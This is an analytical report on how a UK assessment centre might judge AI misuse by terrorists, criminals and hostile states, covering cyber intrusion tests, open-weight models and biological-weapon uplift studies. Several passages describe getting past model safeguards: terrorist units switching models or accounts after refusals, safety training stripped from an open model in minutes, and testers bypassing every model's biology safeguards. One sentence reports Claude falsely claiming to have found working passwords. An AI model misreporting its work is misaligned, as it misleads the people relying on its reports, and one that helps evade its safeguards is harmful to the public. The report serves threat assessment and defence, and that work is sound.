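If two organisations still cannot agree on something significant, PHIA requires analysts to tell the customer. This limits what "a single version of the truth" can mean. Suppose AISI's experts think a model could break into most power companies, and the NCSC's experts think the companies' defences would stop it. Under PHIA's standards, AITAC would have to explain the disagreement rather than choose one view or write a vague sentence that both sides could accept. The disagreement might concern one point, such as how quickly the companies install security updates.

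Challenge also depends on having enough experts. If AITAC has only one person who understands how to test models, colleagues in the centre may miss that person's mistakes. AITAC could ask other scientists at AISI to check the work, but they may be reviewing tests they ran themselves.

The finished paper should begin with its main judgements, so that a busy reader can find them. PHIA also expects analysts to explain how these judgements differ from earlier published ones. The analysts keep a fully referenced version, including evidence against their conclusions, so that others can later check their reasoning. They may describe the risks and costs of different options but should not make the policy decision.

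Releasing the paper can be complicated because the information in it has different owners. Under the police system, an owner can restrict a report to covert work or require others to ask before preparing a version for more readers. Staff remove anything that could identify the source or reveal a sensitive method. AITAC may need similar permission from MI5, the NCA, foreign intelligence services and AI companies for a single paper. The framework advises analysts to contact the owners early, since a paper about a new model becomes less useful with each week of delay.

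Analysts can also write several versions of an assessment. A minister might receive the full secret version, while a water company receives two pages that describe the method of attack but leave out how anyone learned of it.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how the parts of a threat judgement fit together. All the numbers in this example are invented, and there is no evidence that AITAC makes such calculations. UK analysts generally give their judgements in words.

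The question is whether a criminal group will use an AI agent to disable a company's network within a year. Three things must all be true:

1. The group intends to do it. The analysts put the probability at 0.8, based on an informant and some intercepted messages.
2. The group gets access to a capable enough model. If it has the intent, the analysts put this at 0.75.
3. The group succeeds against that network within the year. If it has both the intent and the model, they put this at 0.2, based on model tests and what they know of the company's defences.

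The probability of the whole event is the product of the three:

0.8 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.12

The answer is 12%, or "highly unlikely".

The second and third figures are conditional on the earlier steps having happened, because the steps affect one another. Perhaps only a third of criminal groups could obtain a capable model, but a group set on this attack will try harder than most, so using the figure for all groups would make the answer too low.

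AISI then tests a new model, and it does much better than the old one. The analysts raise the third figure from 0.2 to 0.5:

0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.30

The estimated probability is now 30%, two and a half times the earlier figure, but the wording has only changed from "highly unlikely" to "unlikely". A minister who reads quickly could miss the change, so AITAC has good reason to follow PHIA's rule about explaining differences from earlier judgements.

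The table shows what happens when other figures change.

| Situation | Intent | Access | Success | Result | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 12% | Highly unlikely |
| New tests | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 30% | Unlikely |
| New tests, but the developer restricts access to the model | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12% | Highly unlikely |
| New tests, but the group has little interest in the attack | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2% | Remote chance |
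| A model that always succeeds | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 60% | Likely |

A model test is therefore not a threat judgement by itself. The same test result is consistent with a 30% chance of an attack by one group and a 2% chance by another. Even a model that never failed would raise the chance to only 60%, because the group might lack the intent or be unable to get the model. If the developer responds to the test by restricting access, the danger may fall back to its original level.

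The 0.5 is also a judgement rather than a raw test score. If a model breaks into a simulated network in nine tests out of ten, the analysts might still choose 0.5 because the real company has staff who watch for intruders. The number of attempts also matters. If one attempt has a 20% chance of success and the group can make three independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%. Repeated attempts would then add nearly as much danger as the new model.

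An error in one factor changes the answer by the same proportion. If the informant exaggerated and the true figure for intent is 0.4, the 30% becomes 15%, however good AISI's tests are. Small errors in the same direction compound. If each of the three figures is a quarter too high, the result is almost twice what it should be.

Suppose instead that the analysts are unsure of all three figures. They think intent and access could each be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, and success from 0.3 to 0.7. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 11%, and multiplying the highest gives 57%. Their best estimate may still be 30%, but the plausible answers run from "highly unlikely" to "likely". They should report "unlikely" with low confidence and explain which figure they would most like to improve.

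If that figure is intent, more model tests will not help much, and MI5 would do better to look for a second informant. Even when the numbers are rough, breaking the judgement into parts shows where new information would be most useful.

### Where assessments go wrong

Tests go out of date. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes AI agents as making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios, so a test from last year may be a poor guide to the model a criminal can use today, even though the report still looks just as authoritative. The NCSC's judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" dates from May 2025, before any of the 2026 models existed, so it is not a current estimate.

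The NCSC has kept its AI assessments up to date by repeating them. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years, and its May 2025 assessment covered the period to 2027. By June 2026, RUSI reported, its judgements extended to 2028. But the first two assessments were 16 months apart, which is a long time in AI. AITAC could state which models each judgement depends on, so that readers can tell when it is out of date.

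Another problem is missing data on failed attempts. A successful attack on a hospital becomes known quickly, but if a criminal asks a model for help, gets useless code and gives up, probably nobody will hear about it. Suppose the authorities know of ten successful AI-assisted break-ins. Without knowing whether there were 20 attempts or 1,000, they can't tell whether the success rate was 50% or 1%.

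Failed attempts are harder to see than successes, so evidence that misses them makes AI look more effective than it is. It also makes interest in AI look less common than it is, because people who tried and failed are not counted. In the worked example, the first error would make the figure for success too high and the second could make the figure for intent too low. Analysts cannot count on the two errors cancelling out. AI companies' records of blocked and abandoned attempts would help, at least for models that run on the companies' own computers.

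The hardest mistake to notice may be counting one source several times. An AI company might publish a report about a gang that used its model. A newspaper covers it, an academic cites the newspaper, and a foreign intelligence service mentions the case in a summary for MI5. An informant who has read the news then tells his handler about it. AITAC would have five reports, all based on the company's claim.

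Counting reports of the same claim as independent can change a judgement a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that analysts start with a 20% belief that the gang has a working AI tool (odds of one to four), and that each independent report should double the odds. One report raises the probability to 33%, or "unlikely". Five independent reports would raise it to 89%, or "highly likely", but if all five come from the same claim, it should still be 33%.

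The College of Policing tells staff to check that supporting information does not come from the same original source as the report it supports. The rules that protect informants make this harder. Staff must leave out of the text whether a source is human or technical and how close it was to the events, so two reports from one informant may look like reports from two. Usually, only the organisation that owns the original reports can tell. AITAC has an advantage if its MI5, NCA and NCSC staff work together, because each can ask their own organisation where a report came from. The company's claim could still reach them through a foreign service that refuses to identify its source, and AITAC should then treat the report as possible repetition and give it little extra weight.

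## Assessing the use of AI by terrorists, criminals and hostile states

Reports differ on how far McCallum said terrorists had got with AI. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reported that they were already exploiting it to improve their attacks. *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) quoted more cautious words from the speech, which described terrorists as "seeking to exploit AI" and AI-enabled drones as "adding a new twist". *MI5 Chief warns of growing terror AI threat* (LADbible, 2026) likewise reported that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to exploit AI. An attempt is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that the AI helped. MI5 has not published the cases, so outsiders cannot judge how much AI helped these people, if at all.

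### What terrorists have done with AI

The most detailed public evidence comes from north-east Nigeria, where the jihadist movement Boko Haram is fighting a war that has killed about 43,000 people. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. The former members said the group had begun using AI years earlier.

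ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* describes how both main factions had set up AI units of five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to the unit, which put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or another commercial model and passed back the advice. Operatives linked to ISIS gave one faction laptops and paid subscriptions, and trained its commanders in person between 2023 and 2025. When a model refused a request, trained users tried another model or account, or asked their trainers for help.

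The former members credited AI with more powerful bombs and better tactics. One said the group had lost 60 of the 200 fighters it sent on one attack, and had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. But one faction lost fighters after using AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film, which was meant to get them over the trenches around army bases. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. An insurgent army can absorb such losses, but a lone plotter in Britain has no one to replace him, so bad advice from a chatbot would probably end the plot.

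These accounts rely on the memories of a few former members of the group, and anyone outside the AI units would have known about the tools mostly at second hand. But members of two rival factions told similar stories, which would be an odd coincidence if they had invented them. The larger weakness is that Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks. HSToday reports that Juelich does not claim AI allowed attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. But ASIS International quotes a passage that seems to go further, in which several improvements together "enabled complex operations" such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and an AITAC analyst would want to see the interviews behind the second.

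The evidence is also dated, since most of the use took place in 2024. AI companies told the *New York Times* that their safeguards had improved a great deal since then. The models have improved too, so a group with the same training might now face more refusals but get better answers when it avoids them.

In Europe and North America the known cases are fewer and smaller. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI across both continents since the start of 2025, or about one every two months. ICCT analysed twelve plots in which plotters used a chatbot for support, and left out the much more common use of AI for propaganda.

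The count of eleven plots is a minimum, because police do not always disclose what they find on a suspect's phone. So many people now routinely use chatbots that some plotters would have used one even if it had not helped them. The count can therefore show that terrorists use AI, but researchers would have to compare these plotters with similar ones who did not use it to show that AI makes them more dangerous.

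The bombing in Delhi in November 2025 shows how difficult this is even in a single case. Indian investigators alleged in a charge sheet that the main suspect, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, learned about making explosives from both YouTube and ChatGPT, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If he used both, it is hard to tell what he could have done with YouTube alone. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports the same use of ChatGPT, based on work by Tech Against Terrorism, a group that monitors extremists online. Both accounts may go back to the Indian investigation, so AITAC should check before treating them as independent.

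The table shows what AI seems to have added in the cases where some details are public. It includes an older British case, the attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

| Case | Reported use of AI | What AI seems to have added |
|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested with a crossbow, had discussed his plan with a chatbot "girlfriend" | Someone to confide in. There is no sign of technical help |
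| Boko Haram, mostly 2024 | Specialist units asked commercial models about weapons and tactics, and reviewed attacks with them | Bigger explosions and better use of small units, by former members' accounts. Nobody has measured the gain |
| Delhi, November 2025 | The main suspect allegedly researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube | Perhaps a quicker or clearer explanation. YouTube may have been enough |
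| Montreal, August 2026 | A teenager allegedly used AI in possible planning for a school attack | Unknown, because police have withheld the details |

### Whether AI makes terrorists more dangerous

CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It argues that most terrorist groups stick to methods that work, because a failed attack wastes money and exposes the group. Guns and bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Plots usually fail because the plotters panic, lack experience or make mistakes with logistics. AI can explain and organise information, but it cannot give a nervous beginner experience or find him accomplices he can trust. CSIS therefore predicts that AI will make the least skilled attackers modestly more competent, which would still matter in a country where many attackers act alone.

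*Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, a May 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal published at the US military academy West Point, reaches a similar conclusion. In the 1970s, it notes, the Provisional IRA built bombs with a Swiss pocket timer made to remind motorists when their parking ran out, because the timer was cheap and reliable. The article takes this as typical of how terrorists innovate, by finding new uses for everyday things rather than adopting advanced technology. However, chatbots are now everyday things too, since they cost little or nothing and run on any phone. The example is therefore good evidence that terrorists won't build their own AI models, but it gives little reason to doubt that they will use other people's.

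These two sources are not fully independent, because CSIS supports its view by quoting the CTC Sentinel article's remark that such fears often rest on "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use". CSIS published its brief on 10 July 2026, the same day that Cambridge published Juelich's study, so neither source took the Nigerian interviews into account. The CTC Sentinel article also says that groups in some of the worst-affected countries may be slow to adopt AI because internet access is limited, citing Chad, where only 13% of people were online in 2025. Boko Haram, which operates around Lake Chad, got round limited access by giving laptops to a few trained people and letting them answer everyone else's questions.

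Juelich and CSIS are partly answering different questions. Juelich's evidence is about adoption, and shows that at least one large group took up AI earlier and in a more organised way than most researchers had thought. CSIS's prediction is mainly about results, and the interviews do not refute it, because bigger bombs and smaller raiding parties are changes to existing kinds of attack. For Britain, the CSIS view seems the better starting point, because most of the recent threat comes from individuals and small groups with no AI unit behind them. AITAC should watch for ISIS coaching such people online. Juelich thinks similar training has probably reached other ISIS affiliates, but infers this from the way ISIS usually spreads skills.

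Tests of chatbots show what terrorists might get from them in future. On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases and got "genuinely usable" information in response to 32% of the requests. ASIS International says the models refused 57% of the time. If both figures describe the same test, about one request in nine got an unusable answer.

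ICCT describes this result as a third of the *models* giving helpful answers, which would mean that two thirds of them were safe. DW reports that a third of the *requests* got helpful answers, in which case every model could have failed some of the time. A minister who read only ICCT's summary might think that banning nine unsafe models would solve the problem. The tests also covered only the models' answers, and the investigators did not have to obtain materials, keep a secret or go through with an attack.

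"AI-enabled drones" can mean drones built with a chatbot's advice or drones that use AI in flight. Some of Juelich's interviewees said they had asked AI how to build better armed drones. A drone that uses AI in flight, for example to recognise a target when defenders jam its signals, is potentially a more serious weapon. The war in Ukraine has sped up the development of such drones, and CSIS expects terrorists to be able to adapt commercial software for them. CSIS gives examples of terrorists using drones, but none in which the drone chose its own target.

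### Propaganda and the criticism of McCallum's speech

Terrorists have used AI to make propaganda. Islamic State Khorasan, ISIS's branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region, released fake news bulletins after the March 2024 attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall. Two months later, a video showed a computer-generated newsreader reporting an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan. The group has reportedly run AI courses for its media staff since 2023. With a synthetic presenter, terrorists don't have to show a real person whom police could identify or arrest, and machine translation lets a small media team reach people in many languages.

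It is much less clear whether this material recruits anyone. Most terrorist propaganda fails, and AI also lets every other organisation produce more content, so each item faces more competition for attention. AI can tailor propaganda to each reader, which concerns McCallum, but the CTC Sentinel article found no studies showing that terrorist groups target individuals in this way.

Farah Pandith and Ezra Hess thought McCallum had missed the more important problem. In their Council on Foreign Relations commentary, they praised his call for the whole of society to respond, but wrote that the speech "only scratched the surface" of the danger from echo chambers driven by algorithms. Social media companies' algorithms tend to show users more of whatever has held their attention, so even without any clever use of AI by terrorists, a teenager who lingers on one extremist video may soon be watching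 little else.

MI5 does not appear to have replied publicly. The CTC Sentinel article offers a possible reply. It argues that people resist persuasion and that radicalisation depends mainly on social relationships, and it calls fears about mass persuasion through targeted social media content drastically overblown. But this argument concerns the average user, and terrorism needs only a few recruits. Content that fails to persuade a million viewers could still matter a great deal to one isolated 13-year-old. CSIS has a similar worry about companion chatbots, which can agree with a lonely person's grievances for months. It also warns that most isolated people never become terrorists, so a chat log full of grievances is poor evidence that someone is about to attack.

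Pandith and Hess have a point that matters for AITAC's design, because if the centre studies only what people ask AI to produce, it could miss the older AI systems that recommend what to watch. MI5 has not said whether the centre's work covers recommendation systems.

Dominic Adler's criticism was broader. Writing for the opinion site UnHerd two days after the speech, he said it read like a spy film script, and his headline called MI5 "woefully underprepared" for the next foreign terrorist threat. MI5 seems not to have answered him either. The arrests and disruptions that McCallum described suggest that MI5 can detect some terrorists who use AI, but nobody outside MI5 knows how many it misses. The Nigerian evidence gives Adler some support, because ISIS had been training people to use AI for about three years before Juelich published a detailed account of it. MI5 may have known earlier from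 secret sources. The founding of AITAC suggests that MI5 saw a gap in its own knowledge, but an assessment centre would do little about a shortage of investigators. AI can also help the agencies translate intercepted calls and search seized devices, at the risk of casting suspicion on innocent people.

### Criminals

How AI helps criminals depends on the crime. The NCA has warned since 2023 that offenders use AI to make sexual images of children. Making such an image is a crime under British law, so there is little need to ask whether AI contributed to a later harm. These images also create work for investigators, who have to find out whether a picture shows a real child in need of rescue.

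In fraud, which the NCA also investigates, AI mostly saves labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had disrupted a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment and romance scams and to impersonate police. Scam centres existed long before ChatGPT and employed large numbers of people to write to victims. A model lets them write to more people, in better English, with fewer staff. The right measure of the threat would therefore be how many people lose money and how much scammers spend to cheat each one, but an AI company cannot see either figure in its chat records.

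The most worrying change is in hacking, where AI can replace skill. Google reported in May 2026 that criminals were preparing to attack many systems at once through a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used AI to develop the attack. Criminals without the expertise to find such flaws have usually had to buy them. A month later Anthropic described growing use of its models for writing malicious software and stealing passwords and data. The growth probably reflects both more crime and better detection by Anthropic.

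All three company reports appear in RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary by George Balston. They are good evidence that criminals find AI useful enough to keep using it, but they do not yet show that crime as a whole has changed. The CTC Sentinel article, published in the same month as Google's report, said that AI had not significantly disrupted the business of cybercrime, but that criminal and state hackers with AI could be a far greater danger than terrorists with AI, in both likelihood and harm.

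### Models that anyone can download

Balston's main subject is open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions, set during training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own computers, so they can add safeguards, close a criminal's account or withdraw the model. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 on the US government's orders. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can make unlimited copies, which can't be recalled.

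Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. A developer can train one to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this training. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, did so with a small Meta model in about five minutes for less than a dollar. Companies can also use a separate filter to check what goes in and out of a model, but a criminal who runs the model himself will leave the filter out. Many people instead rent access from hosting companies. Balston read the published documents of five well-known hosts and found that none described a compulsory filter on every request and answer.

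Cost is still an obstacle to running the most capable open-weight models. Balston estimates that the equipment to run one of the best models of July 2026 would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. A successful ransomware gang, which locks companies' files and demands payment, could afford this, but a teenager could not. The teenager could use the same model for a small fee through a hosting company, which spreads the cost over many customers, but the company might then hold records that police could ask for. Smaller models are much cheaper to run. The model-sharing site Hugging Face offered 368,944 text-generating models on 26 May 2026, according to CSIS, although few of those would be nearly as capable as the best.

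According to Balston, most of the documented criminal activity so far has used closed models. But the companies that run closed models also write most of the reports, and they cannot see criminals who have switched to open-weight models, so the reports may understate how much criminals use them. The NCA and the police could help fill this gap by recording which models they find on seized computers.

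Open-weight models also have benefits. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls them the "lifeblood" of open research, because outside scientists can inspect and test them. They also let a hospital or government department use AI without sending its data to a foreign company. Ministers need an assessment that covers these benefits as well as the criminal uses.

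### Hostile states and cyber attack

There is less public evidence on states, because they hide their operations and the governments that detect them keep much of what they learn secret. The best-known case comes from Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making the key decisions. Claude also sometimes falsely reported that it had found working passwords. The AI mainly added speed and labour, which a state can also get by hiring more hackers, so a state gains less from AI than a weak criminal group does, though it can use what it gains to do more harm.

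States may also pass AI tools or skills to groups that act for them. CSIS considers Iran the most relevant example, because of its cyber capabilities and its ties to armed groups across the Middle East. It expects such help to concentrate on influence campaigns, propaganda, cyber disruption and selective support for the groups, rather than indiscriminate catastrophic attacks. Governments like to control what their proxies do, and a group with a powerful AI system might act against its sponsor's wishes. This is a forecast, and CSIS gives no confirmed case of a state supplying AI to terrorists.

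AI could make it harder to tell attacks by states from attacks by criminals. Investigators have often treated a very skilful attack as a sign that a government was behind it. If a criminal gang can get the same skill from a model, skill becomes much weaker evidence of a government's involvement. The problem is worse for Britain because, as McCallum said, Russia and Iran already hire criminals.

As RUSI notes, the NCSC judges that AI will "almost certainly" continue to make cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, which on the probability yardstick means a chance of at least 95%. It also expects open-source and commercial models to let a wider range of people carry out attacks. Neither judgement includes an estimate of how large the change will be, so the first would be correct whether attackers became 2% more efficient or ten times more efficient. The NCSC chief's warning of AI-powered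 attacks on critical infrastructure within two years is more specific and can be checked at the end of 2028.

### AISI's test of a simulated company network

A test result from AISI suggests that the change may be large. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised the hardest of its simulated company networks, without human help, in every run they completed. AISI's engineers had hardened the network and had planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. A run with GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168.

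The speed of progress matters as much as the result. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a much smaller, weakly defended AISI network. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded against AISI's harder network. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. That judgement now needs revision, at least on what the models are able to do.

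The conditions of the test made the models' task easier in some ways and harder in others.

| Condition | Effect on the result | Real situations like it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | Shows what the models can do, which may be more than a customer can get from them | An attacker who has found a way round the safeguards, or has an equally capable model without any |
| No active defenders | Nobody could notice the intruder and lock it out | A small firm without security staff, or a larger one with nobody on duty at night |
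| Extra starting access, because of a setup error | Spared the models part of the work of getting in | An attacker who has already stolen a password or bribed an employee |
| A hardened network with no planted weakness | Made the task harder | A company that looks after its systems well |

The lack of defenders in AISI's test probably matters most for large companies. A bank has people and software watching for unusual activity, and they may easily notice a model that makes thousands of attempts. AISI's result does not show how long the intruder would last before someone cut it off. A charity or a small supplier may have no such protection, and its network is probably less secure than AISI's test network, so the test could understate the danger to organisations like these.

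The extra access offers limited reassurance, because attackers often steal passwords, commonly through fraudulent emails, which AI writes well. The error still means that AISI has not yet shown that these models can break into this network with only the access it had planned to give them. Before telling ministers that they can, AITAC would want AISI to repeat the test without the error. AITAC should also ask how many runs the models did not complete, and why.

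The low cost matters because criminals do not need to succeed every time. Suppose that attacking a real company costs the same $168 and that only one attempt in 50 works (an invented figure). Each break-in would then cost $8,400 on average, and the attacks could still be profitable if one victim paid a large ransom. A low success rate is a bigger problem for states and terrorists, who often want one particular target. In all these cases a person chooses to attack, and AISI's test does not show whether a model would do so on its own, which is a separate danger.

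For now, OpenAI's safeguards keep most criminals from carrying out an attack like the one AISI tested, and OpenAI can close the accounts of those who get past them. That protection may not last long. AISI has said that open-weight models could soon match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber are older than the models that beat the hard network, so there may be some time before open-weight models can do the same. Once someone publishes the weights of a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its users will be able to switch off its safeguards, and British companies will have to depend on their own defences.

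## Assessing AI and biological weapons

Of the possible misuses of AI, biological weapons worry McCallum most, but AITAC has no past cases to study. In his October speech he said AI had the "potential to change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons", a threat he described as "not yet realised". According to Anadolu Agency, he added that "these risks are real" and that MI5, GCHQ and MI6 were working closely with AISI on them.

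McCallum did not say whether "not yet realised" means that nobody has carried out an attack or that nobody has even made a serious attempt. He also did not say whether the agencies' work with AISI runs through AITAC. If it does, that would partly make up for MI6's absence from the centre's public list of partners, because MI6 can look for weapons programmes abroad that MI5 would rarely come across.

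### Assessing something that has never happened

No biological attack is known to have used AI in the four years since ChatGPT's release, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of such an attack had been 50% each year, there would have been about a 6% chance of four years without one. The record therefore rules out only very high estimates of the risk, and most of it covers models much weaker than today's.

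The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a partial precedent. It had money and trained scientists but failed to make effective biological weapons in the 1990s. This suggests that textbook knowledge was not the main thing it lacked, but it does not show how much a patient adviser would have helped.

An assessor can get further by splitting the question into parts and looking for evidence on each. Two kinds of AI could affect these parts in different ways. Language models such as ChatGPT explain and advise. Biological design tools are more specialised, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), a US research centre, quotes an official American definition that covers models which help to analyse, predict or generate new biological sequences, structures or functions. Some can design proteins that do not exist in nature, although NTI's *Risky Business* reports that developers are still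 working to make the tools more reliable at predicting which designs will function. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes the usual view that language models "raise the floor" for novices while biological tools "raise the ceiling" for experts.

| Part | Language model | Biological design tool | Where evidence might come from |
|---|---|---|---|
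| Intent | Might encourage someone, or convince them that an attack is feasible | Little effect | Secret intelligence |
| Knowledge | Explains, plans and answers follow-up questions | Might give experts options that no textbook contains | Model tests and written exercises |
| Hands-on skill | Advises when work goes wrong, sometimes from a photograph | Little effect | Laboratory trials |
| Materials and equipment | Can say what is needed but cannot supply it | Little effect | Suppliers and police |
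| Delivery | Might help with planning | Uncertain | Very little that is public |

The only recent public evidence that bears on intent comes from Anthropic, which disclosed five cases in September 2026. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes users who hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* is milder, saying that the cases involved biological work with potential weapons applications and that Anthropic did not claim the users intended harm. Hiding one's country is suspicious, but Anthropic does not offer Claude everywhere, so a scientist in an excluded country would also have to hide theirs to use it for ordinary research. AITAC would need to know who the users were before counting these cases as evidence of intent, and GCHQ and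 MI6 may be able to find out more than Anthropic can.

The probabilities of the parts multiply, as in the earlier example of the criminal gang. Suppose someone already has the intent, and the chances of managing each remaining part, given success in the ones before it, are 0.5 for knowledge, 0.05 for hands-on skill, 0.3 for materials and 0.2 for delivery. With these invented figures, the overall chance is 0.0015, or about one in 670. If AI raised the chance for knowledge from 0.5 to 1, the overall chance would only double, while raising the chance for skill from 0.05 to 1 would in principle increase it twentyfold. An assessor therefore learns more from testing whether AI improves people's laboratory work than from another set of exam questions.

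The probability yardstick might not show a large rise at all, because even a thirtyfold increase would leave this result within its lowest term, "remote chance". AITAC would also have to estimate how many people might try, since AI could lead more people to do so even if each attempt remained very likely to fail.

### Tests on paper and on computers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to October 2025, without naming them. AISI asked the models more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Human experts, most of them with doctorates, scored 38%. Models first beat the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60% higher than the experts, or roughly 61%. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, the lead was almost 90%. Other AI models marked the answers, and AISI says it is still working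 out how far to trust their marking.

The models did much worse on a design task they had to complete from beginning to end on a computer. They had become good at finding the right information in online databases, but they struggled to combine it correctly. The two results are compatible, because errors accumulate in long tasks. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

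This weakness may not have lasted. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-step biology tasks for AI agents that major AI companies use, found that leading models match or exceed human experts. Its tasks differ from AISI's, so the finding does not directly overturn the earlier one. AISI has not published a repeat of its design test with 2026 language models, and the only biology posts on its blog that year, both from 26 October, are about specialised biological tools. But before December 2025 AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AITAC may well have newer results than the public does.

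Because a model's own score does not show what a person could do with it, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a difficult experiment. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times higher for those with AI than for those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The increase in the probability of success is smaller than the increase in the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times higher would mean 54% of the AI group had, or 2.7 times the rate.

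*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants with non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and did better than experts on three of the four sets for which there were expert scores. The comparison with experts may overstate the novices' performance, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. The ratio also doesn't show how accurate the novices were, since a rise from 5% to 21% would produce about the same figure and still leave most answers wrong.

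AI alone often outperformed the novices who were using it, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. That benefit could grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models stop improving.

The two sources seem to disagree about safeguards, probably because they involved different kinds of request. Almost 90% of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models, but many of the novices' questions resembled a difficult biology exam. AISI asked for things that the companies explicitly forbid, and found that biology was one of the best-defended subjects. Its experts needed ten minutes to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. AISI has nevertheless found a way round the safeguards of every model it has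 tested, so AITAC cannot assume that refusals will stop a skilled and persistent user.

### Trials in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with hands-on work. Active Site, the Massachusetts research organisation that ran the test, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

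The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that represented parts of a virologist's work and involved no dangerous pathogen. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was success in all three core tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five people without AI (6.6%).

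With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it. Both trial groups did much worse, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

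The AI group did better on less demanding measures. Of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more of the AI group than of the internet group. On one of the more basic tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets the main result as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right for the models and users tested.

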